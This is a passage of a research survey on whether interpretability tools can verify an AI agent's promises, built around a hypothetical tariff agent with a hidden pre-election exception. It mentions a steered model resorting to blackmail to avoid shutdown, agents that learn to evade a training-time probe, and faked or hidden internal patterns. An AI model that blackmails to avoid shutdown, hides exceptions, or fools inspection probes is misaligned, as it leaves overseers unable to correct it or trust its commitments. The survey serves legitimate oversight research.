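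Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tools were an SAE, an activation oracle and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the results on 1,294 claims:

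| Information available | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |

No tool helped, and this was also true for a second model under study, for predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another AI system spent a night optimising the prompts and settings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with the natural-language autoencoder. Its score fell from 0.793 to 0.654.

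Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the autoencoder's descriptions. These almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, only three (0.6%) came with an explicit statement of the cause. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what a reader could infer from the conversation. In Pando, most tools likewise detected what a decision was about but not what determined it.

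Such descriptions can mislead. In one case, Gemma had to look up what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and it chose the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

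### How much the null result shows

CHIVE tested three tools, all of which read activations. It did not test the methods that helped in Pando, which trace an answer back to the words that produced it. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. They suggest that finding causes may require access to the weights or to circuits. The highest achievable score is unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

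A more basic objection is that nobody needs the prediction, because anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. The trade partner can do this too, since it has a copy of the agent. Karvonen and colleagues accept the objection but defend the test as a stand-in for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without mentioning it. Their argument is reasonable up to a point, since a tool deserves little trust on questions we can't check if it adds nothing on those we can, though it might suit other questions better.

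Being able to run the edit helps the trade partner, who could use CHIVE to learn why the agent raised tariffs in some past month. A complete investigation costs about two dollars. But CHIVE starts from behaviour that somebody has already seen, and the partner is worried about a breach that has never occurred, so a search would first have to find a conversation to edit.

### Training a model to predict its own changes

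Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They showed a model its own conversation and one claim, and trained it to say whether the edit would change its behaviour. They trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, on about 40,000 claims each. Both improved substantially on new claims, including claims about conversations from an automated safety-testing tool not used in the training. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's, which read the same conversations without this training. The larger model had conducted its own investigations, so it was not simply learning from a stronger model.

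To test whether the models had learned to look inside themselves, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and on equally many claims about each other. A model with private knowledge of its own workings should have predicted itself better than the other model could predict it. Neither model did. The training seems to teach how a particular model tends to behave, which another model can learn just as well.

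That helps an inspector, who could train a predictor on experiments with the tariff agent without having to trust the agent's account of itself. But the predictor would learn only from behaviour that the experiments brought out. Longer explanations were also less reliable than yes-or-no answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain the causes of their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak readers predict the effects of edits, but misled strong readers because the explanations were specific, confidently worded and often wrong.

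### What a successful test would look like

A convincing test requires networks that behave identically on ordinary inputs and differently on new ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built such a test with 270 small transformers. Each network had to accept or reject a string of brackets. In training, every string was either properly nested, such as "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "(()". A network could get every answer right by checking the nesting or just by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. The two rules give different answers on strings like "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but is not properly nested.

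All the networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings. On 1,000 of the new strings, some networks followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These networks could not have been using that rule on ordinary strings, because they would have made many mistakes. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

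The researchers then tried to predict each network's rule from its attention patterns on ordinary strings alone. They looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The attention patterns also improved predictions beyond what was possible from the training settings alone.

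However, the patterns did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers removed the attention patterns, networks with one common type of these heads followed the nesting rule more closely. Removing the patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on the new strings, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. An inspector who switches off part of the tariff agent in ordinary months and sees no change therefore learns little about what that part does before an election. A dishonest committer could also more easily fake a pattern that only accompanies a rule, by training an agent to have the pattern without following the rule.

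Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use a model's internal causal mechanisms to predict whether its answers to unfamiliar prompts will be correct. In one task, a model decides whether a price lies between two limits. The researchers find the activations that carry this comparison on familiar prompts. When they test an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with lira in place of dollars, they copy the corresponding activations from it into runs on familiar prompts and check whether the model gives the same answer. If it does, the model is probably still using its usual mechanism, and its answer is more likely to be correct. Across five tasks, this method improved average AUROC for predicting correctness by about 14% over earlier methods.

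The method predicts whether a model's answer is correct, not which choice the model will make. It requires the new input and a mechanism that someone has already found. It could raise an alarm in a month when the tariff agent departs from its usual reasoning, but it could not certify the agent's choices beforehand. Sharkey and colleagues consider predicting a system's behaviour in advance harder than monitoring it, but also more desirable.

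A larger test is under way with advanced mathematical models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants receive an olympiad-level problem and a model that has solved it, then predict whether the model will still succeed or will now fail after specified changes to the problem, such as new numbers. On a sample with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points) and a method based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time (±10 points), compared with 50% for guessing. Entrants may use the model's behaviour as well as its internals, so a winning entry would show that inspection helped only if it beat a purely behavioural method. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting such failures a significant challenge for interpretability.

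For the tariff agent, a test along these lines could start with 200 agents that all keep the agreement in ordinary months, half of them with a hidden exception. Their makers would use several training methods and sometimes try to defeat the inspector. The inspector would see the weights and run the agents only on ordinary months, then record a prediction of what each agent would do in a sealed set of unusual months. A second team would make the same predictions from the agents' behavior in ordinary months, without looking inside. If the inspector caught all 100 agents with an exception, the miss rate for agents made in the same ways would be below about 3%, with 95% confidence. The testers would also have to count how many of the 100 agents without one the inspector wrongly flagged.

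## Goals and plans found inside trained policies

In a few networks, researchers have found activations that represent where an agent is heading. When they changed these activations, the agent headed somewhere else. If the tariff agent had similar activations, an inspector might be able to read its future choices directly from them.

Suppose the inspector finds activations that seem to represent a goal of protecting the steel industry. Four different claims about this goal are easy to confuse:

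- The inspector can decode the goal from the agent's activations.
- The goal affects behaviour, so changing those activations changes the tariffs.
- Nothing else in the network affects the tariffs.
- The goal will go on affecting the tariffs in the same way in new situations.

An accurate probe shows that the inspector can decode the goal, and a successful edit shows that the goal affects behaviour. To certify the policy's future choices, the inspector would also have to rule out or limit every other influence on them, and show that the goal works the same way in months unlike those already studied.

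### A maze agent with two goals

An early example is a network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned much the same reward. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went towards the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goals inside this network.

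About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to positions in the maze. The researchers inspected these grids by eye and found 11 channels that track the cheese. They then copied those channels' activations from one maze into a run on another. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the first maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

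The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation, out of 32,768, at the target location. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. But redirection was less reliable for targets farther from the route to the top-right corner, and it failed for some. Editing all 11 channels helped only slightly. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

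Some edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar edit for the corner worked only when added.

The position of the cheese can be decoded from the network and affects the agent's behaviour, but the 11 cheese channels are not the only influence. A goal's influence can also change in new situations. An inspector who studied only the training mazes could have found these channels and concluded that the agent goes to the cheese. That prediction would have been wrong in 28.6% of about 5,000 new mazes where the agent had to choose. A formula that used three distances in the maze and none of the network's internals was wrong 17.6% of the time.

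### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers trained networks to play by rewarding them for placing boxes and solving levels, without giving them a model of the game or a search procedure. The networks carry activations from one move to the next, so they can store a plan.

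Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a probe to predict from the agent's activations, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. A second probe predicted the agent's own movements. The predictions form routes when drawn on the board. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to favour the long one. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99% of levels when the edits targeted its own path, and in 56 to 81% when they targeted a box's path, depending on the layer edited. Edits based on untrained probes worked at most about a third of the time.

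Those levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on difficult standard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. Its overall F1 score, which penalises both missed pushes and false alarms, was 86.4 out of 100. Edits along the probe's directions produced the intended push 49.3% of the time on average. The rate rises to 82.5% if an edit counts as successful when it works for any of the three alternative directions.

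The edits seemed to fail mainly when the new push would obviously have left a box stuck, so other information in the network probably still influenced the push. Once the editing stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. Decoding alone is not enough, since edits based on the probe for the agent's own movements had the intended effect only 7.1% of the time, even though the probe had an F1 score of 72.3.

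### How the network builds a plan

The same group later worked out much of how this network plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, which they named path channels, store future moves. Many of them represent a single direction. For example, if a "right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box there to the right. Some channels store moves up to about 10 steps ahead and others store moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square if two boxes will cross it at different times.

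The network builds its plans with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies at every square:

1. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and activate path channels on nearby squares.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these fragments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when something blocks it.
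3. Walls and other obstacles cause negative activations. The extension kernels carry these back along the route, which erases its last few steps and lets an alternative grow. This works as a form of backtracking.
4. Where two routes compete for the same square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.
5. A separate set of channels picks out the next move from the plan that remains.

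Experiments support this account. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's move in 86.3% of cases, slightly more often than with the 2024 probe. To test the backtracking, the researchers looked for places where part of a plan faded next to a negative activation, and made that activation positive. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative activations also have other functions.

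The researchers found no sign that path channels record the length of a route, even though the training reward includes a small penalty for every step. On this account, short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, so a longer route with a head start should be able to beat a shorter one. The researchers tested this on a level with routes of 13 and 7 steps by starting the network with both routes already planned except for the last two squares of each. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares of the longer route unplanned and two of the shorter, it chose the shorter.

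An inspector would want this kind of evidence, because knowing the mechanism made it possible to predict a choice that one would not expect from the reward. However, the researchers created the situation by writing a half-finished plan into the network, and that situation may never arise in normal play.

The explanation is also incomplete, and a certificate would have to cover the choices it leaves unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels. Nor could they explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it follows. The main findings are not specific to one network, since four more networks trained from different random seeds developed similar channels and kernels.

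### A plan for one level is not a policy

A plan is a sequence of future actions from one starting point, while a policy covers every starting point. Suppose the inspector reads in March that the tariff agent plans to keep the agreed rates until December. That plan depends on the documents the agent has seen so far, so if the government calls an election in June, the agent may make a different one, just as the Sokoban agent did when researchers stopped editing its plan.

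Reading an agent's plans could still be useful for monitoring, since a trade partner would benefit from several months' warning of a tariff increase. To certify the agent in advance, though, the partner would have to read its plan in every possible situation, which brings back the sampling problem. In Sokoban, an inspector may not learn anything new from reading the plan, because the game is deterministic and anyone with a copy of the network can play a level to the end and record the moves. Nobody can run next year's trade negotiations in advance, but the agent can't plan for unforeseen events either.

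The kernels come closer to describing a policy. They are part of the network's weights, so the same kernels build the plan on every level. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast this with explanations of language models that hold only for the prompt being studied.

Knowing what each kernel does is not enough to predict the outcome on every level. The network trained on 10 × 10 grids, and the 2024 paper tested it on larger ones by replacing the part that outputs moves. It solved long zig-zag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on all larger ones, even though the kernels worked in the same way. The 2025 paper attributes these failures to activations fading as a plan gets longer. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25, though a larger increase could make its plans chaotic.

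### A chess network that overrides its own look-ahead

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search program, but the network can also choose moves by itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied whether the network looks ahead when it plays without search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network does not. Using the network's activations, a probe could predict the best move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

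Those activations also affected the network's choice. The researchers replaced the activations on the square where that later move would end with activations from a slightly altered position. On average, this lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%. In more than 10% of puzzles, zeroing a single number also had a large effect. That number controls how much information passes from the later move's square to the first move's square.

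In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although the probe's accuracy at that distance was low. The network also considers more than one line of play, and its mechanisms vary with the type of position. The attention head that matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved matters less in other positions. An inspector who studied only such captures would get a misleading picture of how the network looks ahead.

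Both studies leave open whether look-ahead decides the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that it sometimes does not. They used the logit lens to read off the top-ranked move at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer, but the network finally played a different one.

The look-ahead still worked in these cases. Future moves affected the network's preferences, and a probe could read them with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. A separate output that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of forgotten puzzles. Most correct solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually played a quieter move instead.

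Sandmann and colleagues suspected that later layers favour safe play. They steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same steering also solved about a third of the puzzles in another set for which no layer had found the answer, so it did more than remove an override. The researchers have not traced exactly how the preference for safety works, but their results are strong evidence that a real mechanism can affect behaviour without determining it.

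The tariff agent could fail similarly. An inspector might find a mechanism that correctly detects whether the partner has kept the agreement, and confirm across hundreds of months that it affects the tariffs, but a later layer could still override it before an election.

### Emotions and personas in language models

The tariff agent would probably be a language model, and researchers have not found anything as complete as the Sokoban network's planning mechanism in a language model. They have found directions for broad concepts that influence what a model does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. To find a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average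 across all emotions.

They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. As the model read the activities, they steered it with an emotion direction on about half of them. The "blissful" direction raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over a rival half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time in the first case and about 15% in the second. Steering with emotions also changed how often the model used blackmail or exploited flaws in its tasks.

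The steering was strong, at half the average size of the model's activations, so the results show that these directions can change preferences but not how much they normally do. Their normal role is probably related to their effect under steering, because across 35 emotions, the directions that were most active on preferred activities also tended to raise preferences most when the researchers steered with them.

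Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions track the emotion relevant to the current passage, not a lasting state that could influence the agent all year. They also trained a probe to detect a character's underlying emotion even when the character hides it or talks about something else. Choosing among 15 emotions, the probe was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the scenario, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages where it responded most strongly contained little recognisable emotion. It had apparently learned peculiarities of its training examples, so it did not reliably detect emotion outside them. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes this line of work as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

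Persona vectors are a similar tool for personality traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from a description of a trait, then use it to monitor or suppress that trait. This could help a committer make its agent more honest, but making an agent less likely to deceive does not determine what it will do in a particular month.

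### Which features change behaviour

An inspector would also have to know which of many similar features to edit. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that both seem to represent the colour green. They are active on similar texts, and both favour words related to green. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

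Of the two features, the one that changed the answer connects to later features for naming colours, while the other connects to later features for writing colours as computer codes. To test whether such connections help predict a feature's effect, the researchers made ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which would change the answer to a given question. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the texts that most activated each feature. Adding the words each feature favours and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. The usual description of a feature is therefore a poor guide to whether it will change behaviour, and the connections help only modestly.

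The same method helped distinguish between several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. In a test where the model could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, it normally refused. Strengthening the feature linked to acting on desperation made it resort to blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect.

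A feature that has no effect on the answer to one question may still determine the answer to another. When the researchers asked for the computer code for green and suppressed the feature that had not affected the grass question, the model gave the code for blue instead.

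## Networks trained to be easier to inspect

A party that wants its commitment believed could train its agent to be readable from the start, instead of leaving an inspector to interpret an ordinarily trained one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that tools applied after training often fail because training rewards only good predictions, whether or not the network computes with concepts that people use.

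Several designs train networks to be easier to inspect, but making a network's parts more readable may not make it any easier to tell whether the network will keep a promise. To verify the tariff agent's promise, an inspector has to see everything that could make the agent raise tariffs.

### Setting most weights to zero

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. A neuron with only a few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others. The networks still learn by predicting the next piece of text, but each training step has an extra stage:

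1. Adjust the weights as in ordinary training.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest entries and set the rest to zero.
3. Lower the share of weights kept as training goes on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the network frozen at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well.

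One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, which are neurons or single channels, and nine connections:

1. An early MLP block reads the opening mark and sets two values. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark.
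3. The head copies the second value from there to the current position.
4. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this explanation covers nine of them. The other 32 may matter in other text.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and the model writes two brackets if the average is above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.15, for example, the model would correctly write two closing brackets when two open brackets appear in 10 pieces of text, an average of 0.2. It would wrongly write one when they appear in 20 pieces, an average of 0.1. As with the Sokoban network, understanding the mechanism allowed the researchers to predict a surprising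 failure. Gao and colleagues found that the full model does make this mistake on long lists, as do dense models of similar ability.

Other circuits may be less trustworthy. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on short stories and again found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. But the search also found a circuit for the nonsense task of following a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". About 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

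In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search for circuits used only sentences in which one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by reading the second name and giving the opposite pronoun. Of Drori's 100 searches, 77 produced a circuit that did well on those sentences. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Drori attributes these failures to the search, not to sparse training. Drori also set the missing signals to zero instead of their averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful.

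In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) delete one weight, record where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. This avoids having to choose tasks in advance. A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. On fresh text, rules passed reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights still have no short explanation.

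In a network with sparse weights, most connections have zero weight and carry nothing on any input, including in the months before an election. If a trade partner's inspector traced every nonzero connection back from the tariff decision and none led to anything about elections, that result would hold in every month. But the connections multiply quickly. If each node takes input from ten others, six steps back could lead to a million nodes.

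Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, in both training and use, than dense models of similar ability. They doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. To use less computing power, they train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating the change to the dense model sharply raised the dense model's probability of writing the other mark. Gao and colleagues suggest doing this only for narrow subjects such as deception, but the inspector would then be examining the sparse model instead of the dense model that makes the choices.

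### Letting only a few neurons act at once

Another approach limits how many neurons are active. An early version used an activation function called the Softmax Linear Unit to discourage many neurons from being active together. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) reports that the unit's inventors acknowledged that weaker activations can hide a neuron's extra meanings without removing them.

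Korznikov and colleagues set a hard limit instead. Each MLP layer in their model computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

where TopK, as in TopK SAEs, keeps only the K largest values. In their main model, only eight of a layer's 8,192 neurons can be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to predict which texts would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense one.

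The researchers also trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, which gives a rough idea of how much an ordinary network compresses.

This design would give the inspector a short list of active neurons for any one month. But the list changes with the input, so a neuron that detects close elections might never appear on it during testing.

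### Forcing decisions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck divides a network into two parts. The first part turns the input into values for concepts that people have named, and the second computes the answer from those values alone. Training penalises wrong concept values as well as wrong answers, so it requires labelled examples of each concept.

Suppose the tariff agent has two parts. The first reads the documents and reports only whether the partner has broken the agreement, and the second sets the tariffs from that report alone. The architecture then guarantees that no other information reaches the decision, which an inspector of an ordinary network would have to prove. If the report can only be yes or no, an inspector can fully check the second part with two tests, one for each answer.

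Of these designs, this one comes closest to making the promise itself readable. An election clause could still be hidden in the first part, causing it to falsely report a violation before an election.

In practice the report is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can carry information beyond what its label describes. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that networks often pack extra information into their concepts during training because it improves their answers. For example, in two months without a violation, the agent might report 0.02 for an ordinary month and 0.04 for one with a close election. Both round to "no violation", but the second part could learn to raise tariffs at 0.04. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that such leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't hurt performance.

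Strict bottlenecks often lower accuracy, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), because they may discard useful information that no named concept covers.

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built a looser bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, it splits the activations h into three parts:

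h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 named concepts, u is a similar sum for a larger set of unnamed ones, and ε is whatever remains. Besides the usual penalty for wrong predictions, training penalises the model for three things:

- misidentifying the named concepts in a passage
- leaving information out of both k and u
- repeating information from k in u

The last step of the network is linear, so its score for any word divides exactly into contributions from individual concepts and a remainder, ε. Named and unnamed concepts together supply about 87.6% of the output's weight. The division is exact by definition, because ε is whatever the concepts don't account for, and it explains only the last step. An inspector might learn that a "retaliation" concept made the agent write "raise tariffs", but the billions of parameters before that step determine when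 the concept becomes active. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

### Confining a capability to one part

If the tariff agent knew nothing about elections, it could not make exceptions for them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train language models so that developers can later remove their knowledge of a subject. The method adds a small module for each subject to every layer and controls which weights learn from which text. Text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. On general text, the training sometimes switches on a random module, so that the shared weights learn to work with or without it. Deleting a module removes most of what the model learned about that subject.

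In a model with 800 million parameters, this worked about as well as training a separate model without the unwanted text, and it used no more computing power than one ordinary training run. When half the training text had no subject labels, it worked considerably better than filtering out the labelled text. The researchers think that once a module specialises in a subject, it also absorbs much of the unlabelled text on that subject.

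*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same principle to reinforcement learning, using monitors that miss some kinds of unwanted behaviour. A committer might similarly try to confine any tendency to break agreements to one removable part of the network.

However, a model can still predict text on a topic after the module for that topic is deleted. In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues removed the module for stories about deadlines. The model still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. A model that had never seen such stories did about as well, matching an ordinary model at 65% of its training, because predicting them depends largely on general knowledge of language. The tariff agent would also still read election news and could work out what it needed from that. Roland and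 colleagues add that it may be impossible to cleanly separate an unwanted capability from a useful one when the two overlap. A trade agent needs to understand its partner's domestic politics, so it would be hard to remove the same knowledge about its own country.

More broadly, Leskelä doubts that the parts of a capable agent's reasoning would be fully separable in a complex world, and thinks a modular agent might defect in secret by using modules that each look trustworthy.

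### What happens at larger scale

Making a weight-sparse network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes it both more capable and easier to read. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues described the same limit a year later. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Leo Gao's forum post about the work, wrote that the circuitry for an agent's high-level goals and principles presumably involves far more than a few neurons and attention channels. The tariff agent's decision rule would probably resemble those goals and principles more than it would a rule for closing quotation marks.

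Korznikov and colleagues are more hopeful about sparse activations. They trained 35 small models and found that making a model 2.3 times as wide roughly offsets the accuracy lost by cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8. The models had only five layers and were trained only on children's stories.

The other two designs have reached larger sizes. Madsen and colleagues trained models across three orders of magnitude of computing power, and all four of their measures of interpretability improved with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In larger models, removing a module hurt performance on that module's subject more, and brief retraining recovered less of it. They trained the largest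 models only once and did not test how later training for chat or safety affects the separation.

So far, the designs that scale leave most of the computation unexplained, and the one that exposes individual connections does not scale.

### Whether readability could pay for itself

The statistician Cynthia Rudin has argued that making a model readable often sacrifices less accuracy than it seems to. As Leskelä summarises the argument, many different models can usually account for a dataset about equally well, so some of them are probably simple enough to understand.

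Leskelä suspects that this extends poorly to general agents, especially when they compete and computing power is limited. A loan-approval model only has to fit a table of past loans, whereas a tariff agent has to read anything a government might write. Leskelä allows that general intelligence might have compact building blocks, perhaps because the world is fairly simple.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, hope that readable designs will not have to sacrifice capability, but they offer no experiments. A committer might accept some loss anyway if readability won it agreements it could not otherwise get. Here is an example with invented figures:

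- A country's best agent earns it 100 million dollars a year. A readable agent is 10% worse, which costs 10 million.
- A trade agreement is worth another 30 million a year.
- The partner will sign with a probability of 20% if the agent is opaque and 80% if it is readable.

Readability then adds 0.6 × 30 = 18 million on average, for a net gain of 8 million after its cost of 10 million. The country breaks even if readability raises the chance of an agreement by about 33 percentage points, from 20% to about 53%. A design that makes more of the agent's parts readable but leaves the partner almost as worried about elections might raise the chance only to 30%, which would add 3 million on average and cost 10 million.

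Suppose that a weight-sparse agent performs as well as the opaque one but needs 100 times the computing power. If running the opaque agent costs half a million a year, the sparse one costs 50 million, far more than the agreement brings in. The country would break even if the sparse agent needed 37 times the computing power. If only 1% of the agent's computation had to be sparse, the extra cost would be just half a million, but the partner would have to trust the other 99%.

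### When the inspection score becomes the target

Once a tool can measure how readable or honest a network looks, developers may be tempted to train the network to score well on it. Suppose a probe detects when the tariff agent uses information about elections, and training penalises the agent whenever the probe responds. The agent could stop using that information, or it could use it in a way the probe doesn't detect. Both earn the same score, and training can produce the second result even if the committer doesn't intend any deception.

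Leaky concepts arise in a similar way. The penalty for wrong concepts only requires each label to be accurate, so the penalty for wrong answers pushes the model to pass extra information through the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) concludes from earlier work that accurate concepts do not guarantee an effective bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues reduce this pressure by sometimes replacing the model's own concept values with the correct ones during training, most often at the start.

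Optimising an explanation has a similar effect. Drori optimised circuits to be small and accurate, and some that were both did not match how the model worked. A reply to Drori's post suggests that such a search can delete important components whose effects cancel out. It recommends testing a circuit by deleting random or adversarially chosen subsets of the components outside it, instead of all of them at once.

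*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes the same problem in a tool that rewrites a network's layers as sparse features to trace its circuits. In a toy network with a known mechanism, the tool could replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. In the tariff agent, an exception for elections might enter at one of the steps the tool leaves out.

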